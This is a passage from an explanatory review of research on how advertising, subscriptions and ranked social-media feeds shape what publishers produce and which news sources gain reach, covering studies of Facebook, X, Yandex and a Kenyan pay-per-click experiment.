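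Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, found a similar conflict at a leading European newspaper, which they followed for 40 weeks around a national election in the late 2010s. They looked at polarising articles, those that took a political side or set "us" against "them" in emotional language. When the newspaper published more of these for reasons unrelated to its readers' tastes, people spent longer on the site but were no more likely to subscribe. During the election period, such articles reduced subscriptions and led more subscribers to cancel. Yan and Miller estimate that each additional click on a polarising article cost the newspaper at least 59 times as much in lost subscriptions as it earned in advertising.

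That number is hard to take literally. For the most emotional articles, one extra click during the election supposedly reduced the weekly chance of subscribing by 1.6 percentage points, but the average chance was only 0.63%, so a typical reader's chance couldn't have fallen that far. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The estimate also comes from a newspaper known for covering all sides, and subscribers to a partisan site may want what these readers disliked.

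Publishers may have to depend on subscriptions as advertising revenue goes to platforms and AI summaries reduce visits to publishers' sites. But unreliable sites don't need subscribers if advertisers will still pay to reach their visitors.

### Who pays for misinformation sites

Ahmad, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, traced which companies' adverts appeared on 5,485 websites between 2019 and 2021. They classed 1,276 of these as misinformation sites, using ratings from NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index and lists from earlier research. The label applies to the outlet, not to each of its stories.

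About three quarters of the misinformation sites carried advertising. Among the American sites that NewsGuard rated, only 2.7% of misinformation sites had a paywall, compared with 25% of other sites. In each industry the researchers examined, 46% to 82% of advertisers appeared on at least one misinformation site. These advertisers included household brands, government bodies and universities.

Automated buying accounts for much of this. The researchers followed the 100 most active advertisers of each year week by week. On average, 79.8% of the companies that used digital advertising platforms, which automatically spread adverts across many sites, appeared on misinformation sites in a given week, compared with 7.7% of those that advertised without such platforms. Companies that use the platforms probably reach many more sites of every kind, which would explain some of the gap. The researchers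 counted appearances, not dollars, so their data can't be used to work out how much each site earned.

Most of the managers whom Ahmad and colleagues surveyed didn't know that their company's adverts appeared on misinformation sites, and they strongly preferred to avoid it. They had reason to worry about losing customers. In an experiment with about 4,000 Americans, participants chose a gift card from one of several companies and could later switch. About 17% of those who learned that their chosen company's adverts had recently appeared on misinformation sites switched to another company, compared with 4% of those who weren't told this. Among participants who also learned that advertising platforms had helped to place the adverts, about 14% switched.

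Advertisers' concern for their own brands could therefore partly replace the editorial reputation check. A publisher that doesn't care what readers think of it may still care about losing an advertiser such as Nestlé. But this depends on customers finding out where the adverts appear. The researchers told them in the experiment, but outside it the people most likely to see an advert on a misinformation site are its regular visitors, who may not object.

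### Boycotts and the law

One company's withdrawal does the site little harm in an auction, because the next bidder takes its place. If the shoe shop refuses to advertise on the site with the copied story, the hotel chain wins at 0.8 cents per view. At that price for all 300,000 views, the site's profit would fall from $2,950 to $2,350. The story would lose money only if the price fell below 17 cents per thousand views, so almost every bidder would have to leave.

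Boycotts of whole platforms face the same difficulty. Advertisers have boycotted YouTube, Facebook and Twitter over the content shown next to their adverts. In July 2020 many large companies stopped advertising on Facebook in the Stop Hate for Profit campaign, but Facebook's advertising income still grew that year.

Advertisers have more power when they act together. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to develop common standards for keeping adverts away from harmful content. In 2024 X sued the federation and several large companies, alleging that they had used GARM to organise an illegal boycott, withholding billions of dollars from X because they disliked its moderation policies. The federation closed GARM that August.

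In March 2026 a federal judge in Dallas dismissed the suit because X had not shown that it suffered a kind of harm that antitrust law covers. The federation settled with X in July anyway and promised not to revive GARM or create anything like it, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). X has appealed the dismissal of its claims against ten advertisers. MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice supports the appeal. Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands responded that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Elon Musk bought it, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

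The US government has also acted against the agencies that buy advertising for these brands. In April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, joined a group of states in accusing the largest agencies of collusion that distorted public debate. MediaPost (2026) reported that the six biggest agency groups had all settled by the end of June.

American companies can still decide individually where to advertise, but agreeing on common standards has become legally risky. Such standards could have made a withdrawal of advertising large enough to hurt, but they were an imperfect substitute for the old check because they dealt with harmful content, not accuracy. A shampoo maker may not want its advert beside a report of a massacre, even if the newspaper checked the report carefully.

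NewsGuard's reliability ratings come closer to the old check, and advertisers can use them to decide where to spend. NewsGuard is now fighting the FTC in court over a condition of the merger between two large agency groups, Omnicom and IPG. The condition limits the merged company's freedom to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics, and NewsGuard fears losing clients as a result. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) quotes NewsGuard's lawyer, who told appeal judges in October that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones".

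## How publishers and creators change what they produce

An online publisher that sees how many views each story gets can publish more of what does well. If most of those views come from a ranked feed, the publisher is also learning what the ranking favours, even if no one in the newsroom thinks of it that way.

Newsrooms respond to engagement figures. Capozza and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Sen and Yildirim, who found that stories with more early clicks were more likely to get follow-up coverage. Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer later found that mainstream outlets gave more coverage to stories popular on social media, even among equally newsworthy stories. The effect was stronger at outlets that relied more on advertising.

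### What experiments on users can miss

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have concentrated on whether a ranked feed changes its readers. People who post also learn from ranking what spreads, and over time this changes the posts available to everyone. Clementson calls ranking a "selection environment". The supply can change because publishers learn what does well, or because those whose style already suits the feed grow while others give up. Clementson thinks these changes in supply could do serious damage even if changing someone's feed for a few months hardly alters their opinions.

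An invented example shows why an experiment on users could miss much of the effect. A newspaper posts ten items a day, two angry and eight calm, and a ranked feed gives each angry item 3,000 views and each calm one 1,000. The editors notice and switch to five of each. In the ranked feed, the angry share of what people see from the newspaper rises from 43% to 75%. In a chronological feed, it also rises, from 20% to 50%, because the newspaper posts the same items to everyone.

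A researcher who now moves some users to a chronological feed will find a difference of 25 percentage points. But the newspaper would have stayed at 20% without ranking, so the full effect is 55 points, more than twice what the researcher measures.

Clementson's article is a commentary, and the argument needs evidence that publishers really do adapt.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its ranking would favour "meaningful social interactions". It wanted people to see more posts from friends, family and groups, and spend less time passively looking at public posts. According to *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025), the change substantially reduced the visibility of news, particularly from publishers that relied on unpaid reach.

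The Wall Street Journal published Facebook's point values for interactions in September 2021, using internal documents that the former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen had copied. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how the people involved knew each other.

The documents showed that publishers had complained to Facebook. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, told the company in 2018 that the most divisive material was doing best, which encouraged publishers to make more of it. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. It drew about 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care got little attention.

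Political parties in Europe told Facebook much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

These are the parties' and publishers' own accounts, and parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks. The Polish figure is one team's estimate and isn't compared with what parties did elsewhere over the same period. Facebook replied that its ranking change had not caused the world's political divisions. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint about what parties and publishers chose to post.

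The mix of posts that people see can also change even if producers don't change what they make. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models a loop in which users' reactions make a post more visible, which brings more reactions. In the model, giving more weight to sharing amplifies misinformation. Some of what Facebook's critics noticed after 2018 could have come from this loop rather than from publishers changing their work.

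### One article, two headlines

Newspapers often print an article under one headline and post it online under another. The print headline gives some idea of what the editors would write without a feed in mind. Shen matched the two versions for eleven large American newspapers between 2017 and 2024. Shen scored the headlines' political slant by comparing their language with that of Congress, as Gentzkow and Shapiro had done, and used software to rate their tone.

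Online headlines were on average more negative than print ones. They were also more liberal, except at The Wall Street Journal, where they were more conservative. The wording matters because many people read no further than the headline. Shen cites a study in which users shared about three quarters of Facebook posts with news links without clicking the link.

The slant score is a crude measure. In 2017 The New York Times ran an article online under the headline "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act" and in print under "Republicans' Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act". The online headline scores 7.17 points to the left and the print headline scores zero, although many readers would find "dismantling" the more hostile word.

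To test whether ranking caused the difference, Shen compared the three weeks before and after 19 July 2022, when Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show less political content. Average views per post fell by about 27%. The proportion of viewers who engaged with a post stayed the same, so users' tastes don't seem to have changed.

The newspapers' headlines changed immediately after the announcement. Before it, each extra point of slant in a print headline was associated with an extra 0.71 points of difference between the print and online versions. Afterwards, the figure was 0.41 points, a fall of 43%. Shen found no such change around randomly chosen dates. She also found no change in the gap in tone after the announcement.

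Shen's explanation is that rewriting a political headline takes the same effort as before but now brings fewer views, so newspapers may have reused more of their print wording. In another of Shen's regressions, posts for articles with strongly partisan print headlines became more partisan after the announcement, relative to posts for other articles. Facebook's change brought posts closer to the print headlines, but it may not have made political headlines more neutral.

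Shen also models what readers respond to. The appeal of a post depends partly on

α(s − λ)² − β(s − μ)²

where s is the post's slant, μ is the reader's own politics and λ is the slant the reader expects from that newspaper. The part with β makes a post less appealing the further it is from the reader's views. The part with α makes it more appealing the more it departs from what the newspaper usually publishes.

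If a reader's politics are at 1, a newspaper known for neutrality is at 0, α is 1 and β is 2, the most appealing post has a slant of 2, twice as far from neutral as the reader's own views. As the newspaper publishes more posts like this, readers come to expect them. Once they expect a slant of 1, the most appealing slant is also 1. A reputation for neutrality therefore makes a partisan post stand out, but only until readers stop expecting the newspaper to be neutral.

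Shen estimates that Facebook's ranking made slanted posts roughly three times as rewarding for newspapers as readers' preferences alone would have, and that removing the extra weight the ranking gave these posts would eliminate about 90% of the slant newspapers add online. That percentage depends heavily on the model, which assumes that the only reward for adding slant is more views and engagement on Facebook. Newspapers also write online headlines for search engines, and The New York Times advertised in 2023 for an editor to help with this.

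### Paying writers by the click

A newspaper can pass the pressure for views on to its writers by paying them per view. *Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at a Kenyan news site that paid freelancers 100 shillings, about $0.96, per published article. From September 2017 to January 2018, the site paid a randomly chosen group by page views instead, at rates meant to keep expected earnings the same. The comparison covered 146 writers, who chose their own subjects and didn't know they were in an experiment.

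| Outcome | Effect of paying by the click |
|---|---|
| Views per article | tripled |
| Views per writer per day | +107% |
| Articles published | −74% |
| Earnings per article | +54% |
| Total earnings | −49% |
| Share of writing about politics | +33 percentage points |
| Share of local reporting | −19 percentage points |
| Positive words in headlines | −17% |

Balbuzanov and colleagues estimated that writers produced a quarter as many articles, with three times the views per article and twice the views in total. The first two figures multiply to a lower total, not a higher one, but the researchers estimated each effect separately, so the averages don't have to match when multiplied. A few writers with very large audiences may account for much of the increase.

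The site made more profit because it had more traffic to sell to advertisers and paid its writers less. The articles became more negative, and there was weaker evidence that they also became more toxic. Kenya's Supreme Court had just annulled a presidential election, so political stories may have had an unusually large audience. But both groups of writers could have covered the election, and those paid by the click shifted towards politics much more.

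The change came partly from which writers kept publishing. When pay depended on views, writers who disliked risk published much less, while those who enjoyed it published almost as much as before. More of the site's output therefore came from people willing to gamble on a hit, as Clementson's idea of a selection environment would predict. When the site let another 71 writers choose how they would be paid, only about 31% chose payment by the click.

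Nobody measured whether the articles became less accurate. The site's editors checked articles only minimally before publication, and most often rejected them for being dull, plagiarised, too informal or too similar to an existing one. An editorial team that checked facts more thoroughly might have limited what writers did for clicks.

Balbuzanov and colleagues point out that creators on YouTube or TikTok are in much the same position as these freelancers, because their income can depend on engagement and nobody assigns them subjects. People who post for other reasons may respond less predictably. In one study that Capozza and colleagues review, users wrote fewer toxic posts after a platform removed some of theirs. In another, Twitter users who wrote hateful posts behaved much as before.

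### Emotional headlines and incomplete ones

Professional journalists also respond to payment for attention. Berger (2024), in *How digital media markets amplify news sentiment*, planned to recruit 400 journalists in Germany and randomly assign them to three kinds of pay. One group would receive a flat fee, another would earn more when its headlines got more clicks, and the third would earn more when readers signed up for a newsletter. The journalists would write their own headlines and also choose between positive, neutral and negative ones. Berger would then show headlines to a separate sample of readers and test what they had learnt.

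Capozza and colleagues report that paying the journalists for attention led them to write more negative and more emotional headlines. Attention-grabbing headlines attracted more readers, but those readers learnt less. Berger found that newspapers' headlines were more negative and emotional online than in print, as Shen did in the United States.

Two similar experiments suggest that paying writers for attention may reduce information more consistently than it increases negativity. When Serra-Garcia paid American freelancers for the attention their summaries of scientific studies received, the summaries became less informative but got more clicks. *How an Attention Economy Affects News Headlines* (Nickl, Hills and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) reports an experiment on writing and reading headlines with 1,495 participants. Paying for clicks led to headlines that left out more information or matched their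 articles less well, but it had no effect on negativity.

The Max Planck Society's *Journalism* describes a study of about 40 million online headlines from English-language outlets over two decades, which found a shift from concise headlines to ones designed to win clicks. The study alone can't separate the influence of feeds from that of search engines or publishers' own homepages.

A headline that withholds the main fact gives rivals no error to expose, so the editorial reputation check does little to discourage it.

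### When Yandex stopped sending readers

If publishers write for an algorithm because it brings them readers, they should stop when the readers stop coming. *Platform Power in News Aggregation* (Simonov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) examines this prediction in Russia, where the largest news aggregator, Yandex News, displayed a block of five top stories. An outlet that filled the whole block for a day gained about 380,000 extra visitors. According to Columbia University's summary of a talk by Simonov, the gain was between 23% and 1,000%, depending on the outlet.

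A 2016 law made aggregators liable for the content they cited, and Yandex halved its references to independent outlets. The outlets it removed then shifted towards longer articles and stopped optimising their headlines for the algorithm. Simonov and colleagues conclude that aggregators influence what outlets produce as well as what people read.

The outlets may have changed for other reasons, since they had lost a large source of readers and faced growing political pressure. Longer articles also aren't necessarily more accurate. Dropping the outlets didn't visibly hurt Yandex, whose users kept following its links at the same rate and whose market share didn't fall.

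### Evidence that points the other way

Local newspapers in Norway changed in a different direction. Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues estimated broadband's effect on newspapers by using differences in when it reached each part of the country. Capozza and colleagues report that people read much less in print, and that their online reading rose by about as much. Newspapers' revenue fell sharply because most offered their online articles for free and relied on online advertising. Local newspapers cut costs, but they also reduced their share of tabloid content and supplied more serious news that readers were less likely to find on other sites.

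Broadband brought newspapers more competition, which is different from putting them in a ranked feed. A local newspaper can't easily beat a national site at celebrity gossip, but it may be the only outlet covering the council meeting, so competition may give it a reason to focus on local news. The Kenyan freelancers had the opposite incentive, because they wrote for a national site where a political story could reach far more people than a story about one town.

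Lost income doesn't always push newspapers towards serious news. Angelucci and Cagé found that French newspapers cut back on expensive journalism after television began to carry advertising. The Norwegian result therefore probably depended on what local newspapers could still offer that nobody else did.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that feeds favour bad news. In *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) analysed 6.1 million Facebook posts published between January 2020 and April 2024 by 97 news organisations in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Poland, France and Spain. Only about 13% of the posts were negative, and these received about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than the others. Among political posts, negative ones received 17% fewer reactions and 18% fewer comments. Negativity made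 no significant overall difference to sharing.

If publishers in those countries copied whatever got the most reactions and comments, they would post less bad news. So the same feedback loop can have different results depending on what people engage with.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Talaga and colleagues counted reactions, comments and shares, whereas the Kenyan site paid for page views. Someone may open a story about a fatal fire but feel it would be wrong to like it. Talaga and colleagues also had no figures for how many people saw each post. If Facebook showed negative posts to fewer people, those posts would get fewer reactions even if each viewer was just as likely to respond.

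The studies also compare different things. Talaga and colleagues compared posts about different events, so a report of a flood counted as negative however calmly the newspaper wrote it. In tests on the website Upworthy, readers were randomly shown different headlines for the same story, and each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. People can prefer cheerful stories in general and still click more often on the gloomier of two headlines about the same event.

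Negative posts include both the Polish party's attacks on its opponents and a newspaper's report of a flood. Talaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which social media users were more likely to share negative articles than positive ones, especially about political opponents. Their own sample contains only news organisations, so it can't show whether parties or individual creators gain from attacks.

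The business model matters too, because at the newspaper Martin and colleagues studied, most of the stories that sold subscriptions weren't among the most visited.

But publishers that sell subscriptions still depend on feeds. Capozza and colleagues point out that publishers find many new subscribers through social media and aggregators, where they first have to catch the attention of people who don't know them. A newspaper can therefore invest in more serious reporting and still post it under a headline written for the feed. A study of its headlines could suggest that its journalism was getting worse, even if a study of its articles would suggest that it was improving.

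## Which sources gain and lose reach in ranked feeds

Researchers disagree about whether ranked feeds favour unreliable publishers, partly because they measure reach in different ways. An unreliable site can get more likes per post than a careful newspaper and still have a much smaller audience. The ranking may even be reducing the site's audience.

### Three measures of reach

Suppose a newspaper posts 100 stories a week and a low-quality site posts ten. All the figures in this example are invented.

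| | Newspaper | Low-quality site |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per week | 100 | 10 |
| Reactions per post | 20 | 60 |
| Views per week in a ranked feed | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Views per week in a chronological feed | 80,000 | 25,000 |
| Ranked views divided by chronological views | 1.25 | 0.8 |

The low-quality site has higher engagement, with three times as many reactions per post as the newspaper, but the newspaper has greater total exposure, with five times as many views. The last row measures amplification: ranking increases the newspaper's views and reduces the site's by a fifth. The site would therefore reach more people without ranking, although its reactions alone might suggest that the feed favours it.

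Huszár and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, introduced a more formal version of the last row. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) defines their measure, the amplification ratio, as follows:

amplification ratio = chance that a user sees the posts in the ranked feed / chance that a user sees them in the chronological feed

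A ratio of 1 means that the ranked feed doesn't change a source's reach. X's ranked feed reorders posts and also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the ratio reflects both changes. A new site with hardly any followers has almost no chronological audience, so a few thousand views in the ranked feed could give it a very high ratio. A newspaper that posts every ten minutes already fills its followers' chronological feeds, so its ratio may be low even if the algorithm ranks each of its stories highly.

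### What source quality ratings measure

Researchers cannot fact-check millions of posts, so most studies of reach use ratings of source quality instead. Many use a 2023 list by Lin and colleagues that combines six sets of expert ratings into a score from 0 to 1 for each outlet.

Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, explain that an outlet's score reflects how often it has published false or misleading material, its editorial standards and its transparency. A low score alone can't show which of these caused it. They treat a low score as a sign that an outlet is more likely to mislead, and make no claims about single stories.

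The cut-off between good and bad outlets also matters. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores to sort 40 American news organisations into three tiers of roughly equal size. The low tier includes the Epoch Times (0.26) and Newsmax (0.29), but also Fox News (0.53) and HuffPost (0.57). The tiers don't follow the scores exactly, since ABC News (0.86) is in the medium tier and Newsweek (0.82) is in the high tier.

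Right-leaning outlets tend to get lower scores from experts. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, think expert bias is unlikely to be the reason, because politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate outlets much as professional fact-checkers do.

A more serious limitation for the reputation argument is that each outlet keeps the same score throughout a study, so researchers can compare outlets with good and bad records but can't see whether an outlet loses reach after someone exposes one of its errors.

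### Why false claims spread further

Some earlier research looked at individual claims instead of using ratings. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied claims posted on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 that fact-checkers had judged true or false. They traced each claim's cascades, the chains of reposts starting from an original post. False claims reached more people, spread faster and passed through longer chains than true ones.

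Juul and Ugander (2021) pointed out that large cascades tend to have longer chains whether the claim is true or false. When they compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in shape almost disappeared. False claims still had larger cascades, but they seemed to spread in much the same way as true ones.

A small difference in appeal could be enough to make the cascades larger. Suppose each post in a cascade leads to an average of r further reposts, where r is less than 1. The average cascade then contains

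1 / (1 − r)

posts. If r is 0.8 for true claims, their cascades average five posts. If it is 0.9 for false claims, theirs average ten. Each post of the false claim produces only an eighth more reposts, but the cascade ends up twice as large.

Ranked feeds can't have caused most of what Vosoughi and colleagues observed, because Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, near the end of the period they studied. The true claims in their study also weren't typical of accurate news because, as Mosleh and colleagues note, fact-checkers choose claims that seem important or controversial. A report of an uneventful council meeting, for example, would probably not have been included.

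### Comparing posts by the same user

Mosleh and colleagues studied ordinary news links as well as disputed claims. They collected nearly 11 million posts with links to rated news sites, mostly from January 2024, on seven platforms: X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn.

People who link to Infowars, one of the lowest-rated sites, may differ from people who link to Reuters in how many followers they have and how well they write. To account for this, the researchers compared each user's posts only with other posts by the same user.

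On all seven platforms, users got more likes and reposts when they linked to lower-quality sources. A user's links to the lowest-rated sites got about 7% more than the same user's links to the highest-rated sites. But people posted many more links to high-quality sources, so those sources received far more engagement in total.

These results help explain Li and Gao's finding that posts on X linking to low-quality sources got about a third as many impressions as those linking to high-quality ones. Li and Gao compared posts by different people, and accounts with large followings may link to mainstream outlets more often. If so, a low-quality link could have a small advantage for any given user and still reach fewer people on average.

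Ranking doesn't seem to be the main cause of that small advantage. The advantage was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, and the researchers found a similar pattern on the messaging app Telegram. They suggest that users may prefer what low-quality sources offer, such as novelty, bad news or moral outrage.

X was the only one of the seven platforms with figures for views. Low-quality links got more views there too, but the relationship between low quality and views was only a fifth as strong as for likes and reposts, so most of the extra engagement didn't turn into extra reach. X's software may have limited the spread of these links because many users don't engage with them, or the people who repost them may have few followers.

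The gap also came more from a weak response to a few famous good sources, including The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and Reuters, than from enthusiasm for bad ones. It remained after the researchers accounted for paywalls. Followers may have responded less because they had already seen these outlets' biggest stories elsewhere, though the study didn't test that.

An outlet's politics had no such consistent effect. Conservative news got more engagement on platforms where most news was conservative, and liberal news got more where most was liberal. Across all seven platforms, neither side had a significant advantage. Platforms with more conservative news had lower source quality on average, with a correlation of −0.93, but seven platforms are a small sample.

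The 7% figure comes only from people who share sources of differing quality, because someone who links only to Infowars provides no comparison. The study also left out Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, where far more people get news than on Gab or GETTR. Because the study was observational, some of the difference could come from how users wrote about the two kinds of link.

### Reactions to news on Facebook

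The gap between low- and high-quality sources looks much larger on Facebook. In a separate study from the one on negative posts, Talaga and colleagues examined 5.2 million posts that the 40 news organisations published between January 2016 and February 2025. Posts from low-quality outlets averaged 2,924 reactions (likes and other emoji responses), compared with 1,433 for medium-quality outlets and 915 for high-quality ones.

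These are the outlets' own posts, so the averages depend partly on how many followers each outlet had. Fox News averaged about 8,000 reactions per post and received nearly two fifths of the low tier's reactions. The New Republic, in the same tier, averaged 38. Without Fox News, the low tier would have averaged about 2,000 reactions, still more than twice the high tier's average.

Low-quality outlets got 3.2 times as many reactions per post, but high-quality outlets posted about twice as often, so the average low-quality outlet got only 1.6 times as many reactions per year. In a statistical model that kept the biggest outlets from dominating the results, the tiers differed significantly only around presidential elections.

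None of these figures measures amplification, so they can't show whether Facebook's ranking helped low-quality outlets do better than they would have in a chronological feed.

### When Facebook demoted news

In February 2021 Facebook announced that it would test showing people less political content. It expanded the tests that August, applied the change worldwide in July 2022 and reduced political content further in April 2023. Meta ended the policy in January 2025.

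Talaga and colleagues used software to find the dates when reactions to news changed, and then looked for announcements that might explain them. They worked in this order because Facebook often introduced changes gradually. The table gives their estimates of the reactions to a typical outlet's posts in four of the resulting periods.

| Source quality | April 2020 to March 2021 | June 2023 to April 2024 | April to December 2024 | December 2024 to February 2025 |
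|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,896 | 677 | 1,345 | 2,163 |
| Medium | 1,485 | 524 | 560 | 1,487 |
| High | 1,896 | 395 | 337 | 528 |
| All three tiers | 2,397 | 520 | 633 | 1,193 |

Between the first two periods, reactions to news fell by 78% overall, with drops of 86% for low-quality outlets, 65% for medium-quality ones and 79% for high-quality ones. The news organisations' output stayed fairly steady, so a drop in posting didn't cause the fall. Meanwhile, reactions to posts by 21 non-news pages, including Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League, rose by 78%.

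Reactions are a good but imperfect substitute for views. The correlation between the two was 0.79 among the subset of posts with view counts. Shen found that newspapers' views per post fell after July 2022, which also suggests that Facebook was showing news to fewer people.

The researchers also considered whether Americans had lost interest in Facebook or in news. The number of Americans using Facebook didn't fall, and the share who said they used it for news rose from 28% in 2021 to 32% in 2025. Visits to the websites of some of the same news organisations fell only slightly. In surveys, interest in news dropped by 7% to 10%, far too little to explain a 78% fall in reactions.

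However, the 78% figure probably overstates the effect of the policy, because the first period covers a presidential election and the worst of the pandemic, when people paid unusual attention to the news. The fall is 66% if measured from the quieter period between March 2018 and April 2020, when a typical post got 1,551 reactions.

The comparison with non-news pages may also exaggerate the effect. If Facebook removed news from people's feeds, other posts took its place, and some of those probably came from pages like Netflix's. The policy would then have caused part of those pages' rise, making them a poor guide to what would have happened without it.

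Particular falls are also hard to link to particular decisions. The researchers listed 399 announcements about Facebook's rules and software over about nine years, roughly one every eight days, so almost any date has one nearby. The case for the policy's effect depends more on the length of the decline and the contrast with other pages than on exact dates.

### A platform's policy against users' demand

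Even with these reservations, Facebook's policy seems to have affected reach much more than users' preferences did. At the start, a typical low-quality outlet got more than twice as many reactions per post as a typical high-quality one. In the second period, three years later, it got about a third as many as the high-quality outlet had at the start. Users' tastes are unlikely to have changed that much so quickly.

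A platform could in principle make up for a weakened editorial reputation check by reducing the reach of publishers that mislead people. Facebook's policy doesn't seem to have worked that way. It covered news and politics in general, and high-quality outlets lost 79% of their reactions, nearly as much as low-quality ones.

Low-quality outlets lost slightly more, perhaps partly because many of them, such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, write mainly about politics. That can't be the whole explanation, because the medium tier lost least and also includes political outlets, such as MSNBC and Mother Jones.

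Facebook had aimed at quality more directly in November 2020, when it changed its ranking to improve what it called "news ecosystem quality". Talaga and colleagues cite a study by Bandy and Diakopoulos that used browsing records from 1.3 million Americans. Daily visits to low-quality publishers fell after the change, but it had little effect on their month-to-month traffic.

Total engagement is a poor guide to whether such changes improve the news people see. Fraxanet and colleagues studied how Americans on Facebook engaged with 1,231 popular news sites from 2017 to 2020. They found that the average quality of that news began to decline twice, once as engagement rose and once as it fell. They link both shifts to News Feed updates, but their data can't prove that the updates caused them.

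### After the reversal

On 7 January 2025 Meta said it would stop demoting political content. Reactions to news nearly doubled between the last two periods in the table.

Talaga and colleagues found a statistically significant increase in reactions only for medium-quality outlets, although they describe the increase as confined to low- and medium-quality outlets. Reactions to medium-quality outlets rose by 166%, back to their level in the first period. Reactions rose by 61% for low-quality outlets and 57% for high-quality ones, but neither rise was statistically significant. High-quality outlets were still 72% below their earlier level.

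Low-quality outlets' advantage over high-quality ones also began to grow before the reversal. Low-quality outlets got 1.7 times as many reactions per post in the second period and four times as many in the third, when the demotion was still in force. Their reactions doubled during the third period, which included most of the 2024 election campaign. Users' interest in partisan outlets could therefore still affect reach under a restrictive policy, though reach started from a much lower level.

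The data end on 13 February 2025, only five weeks after Meta's announcement. Donald Trump's inauguration fell within those weeks, so politics may have caused part of the recovery. A longer study could show whether high-quality outlets have since regained their earlier reach.

### Audits of Twitter and X

To measure amplification, researchers need to know what users would have seen without ranking. Huszár and colleagues, a team of Twitter staff and academics, could find out because Twitter had randomly assigned some users to a chronological feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes the experiment as one of the largest of its kind, with about two million users.

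The ranked feed amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. Huszár and colleagues found no evidence that it favoured politically extreme groups. Two outlets with similar audiences in a chronological feed could therefore have had different audiences in the ranked feed. But the researchers grouped outlets by their politics, so the result doesn't show whether careful outlets gained or lost reach compared with careless ones.

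Conservative outlets may have drawn more engagement on Twitter at the time, so the experiment doesn't show that Twitter meant to help the right either. Mosleh and colleagues found that the side that got more engagement in 2024 varied by platform, which fits this explanation. The experiment also took place before Elon Musk bought Twitter and replaced its ranking model.

Outside researchers usually can't assign a platform's users to different feeds, though Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did so in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* by recruiting X users for an experiment. A simpler method is to collect both feeds from the same person, but what someone does in one feed may affect what X shows them in the other. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* argues that this influence would probably make the feeds more alike, so the method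 is more likely to understate amplification than to exaggerate it.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected Twitter users' ranked and chronological feeds at the same time and asked the users about individual tweets. The ranked feed contained more emotional tweets and more that attacked the other political side. Users slightly preferred its tweets overall, but they were less likely to prefer the political tweets it selected. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

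A publisher that wants reach could reasonably conclude from this audit that it should write angrier political posts. But anger is a poor guide to accuracy, since a newspaper that uncovers real corruption will make its readers angry and a fabricated story can be calm. Milli and colleagues measured the tone of tweets and what users thought of them, so their findings don't establish that the ranked feed gave people less reliable news.

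Epstein and colleagues scored 715 X users, and the posts in those users' feeds, on the same 19 personal values, including tolerance, dominance and hedonism. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), they checked which posts were more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the feed of followed accounts.

Posts from accounts that users followed generally reflected their values, but the posts that X amplified tended to go against those values, more so for Democrats than for Republicans. Epstein told 404 Media that the reason for this difference is unclear. X may have more right-wing posts, or Democrats may be more inclined to respond to posts they disagree with.

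Following an account is one of the few ways a reader can reward a publisher for its reputation. If X then gives more space to posts that clash with the reader's values, some of that reward may be lost. A woman who follows three newspapers she trusts could see fewer of their posts and more from strangers who infuriate her. But a post can clash with a reader's values and still be true, and the newspapers she follows may be no more reliable than the strangers. The audit scored posts by the values they expressed, so it can't show whether the sources that gained reach were more or less accurate than those that lost it.

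## What happens when people's feeds are changed

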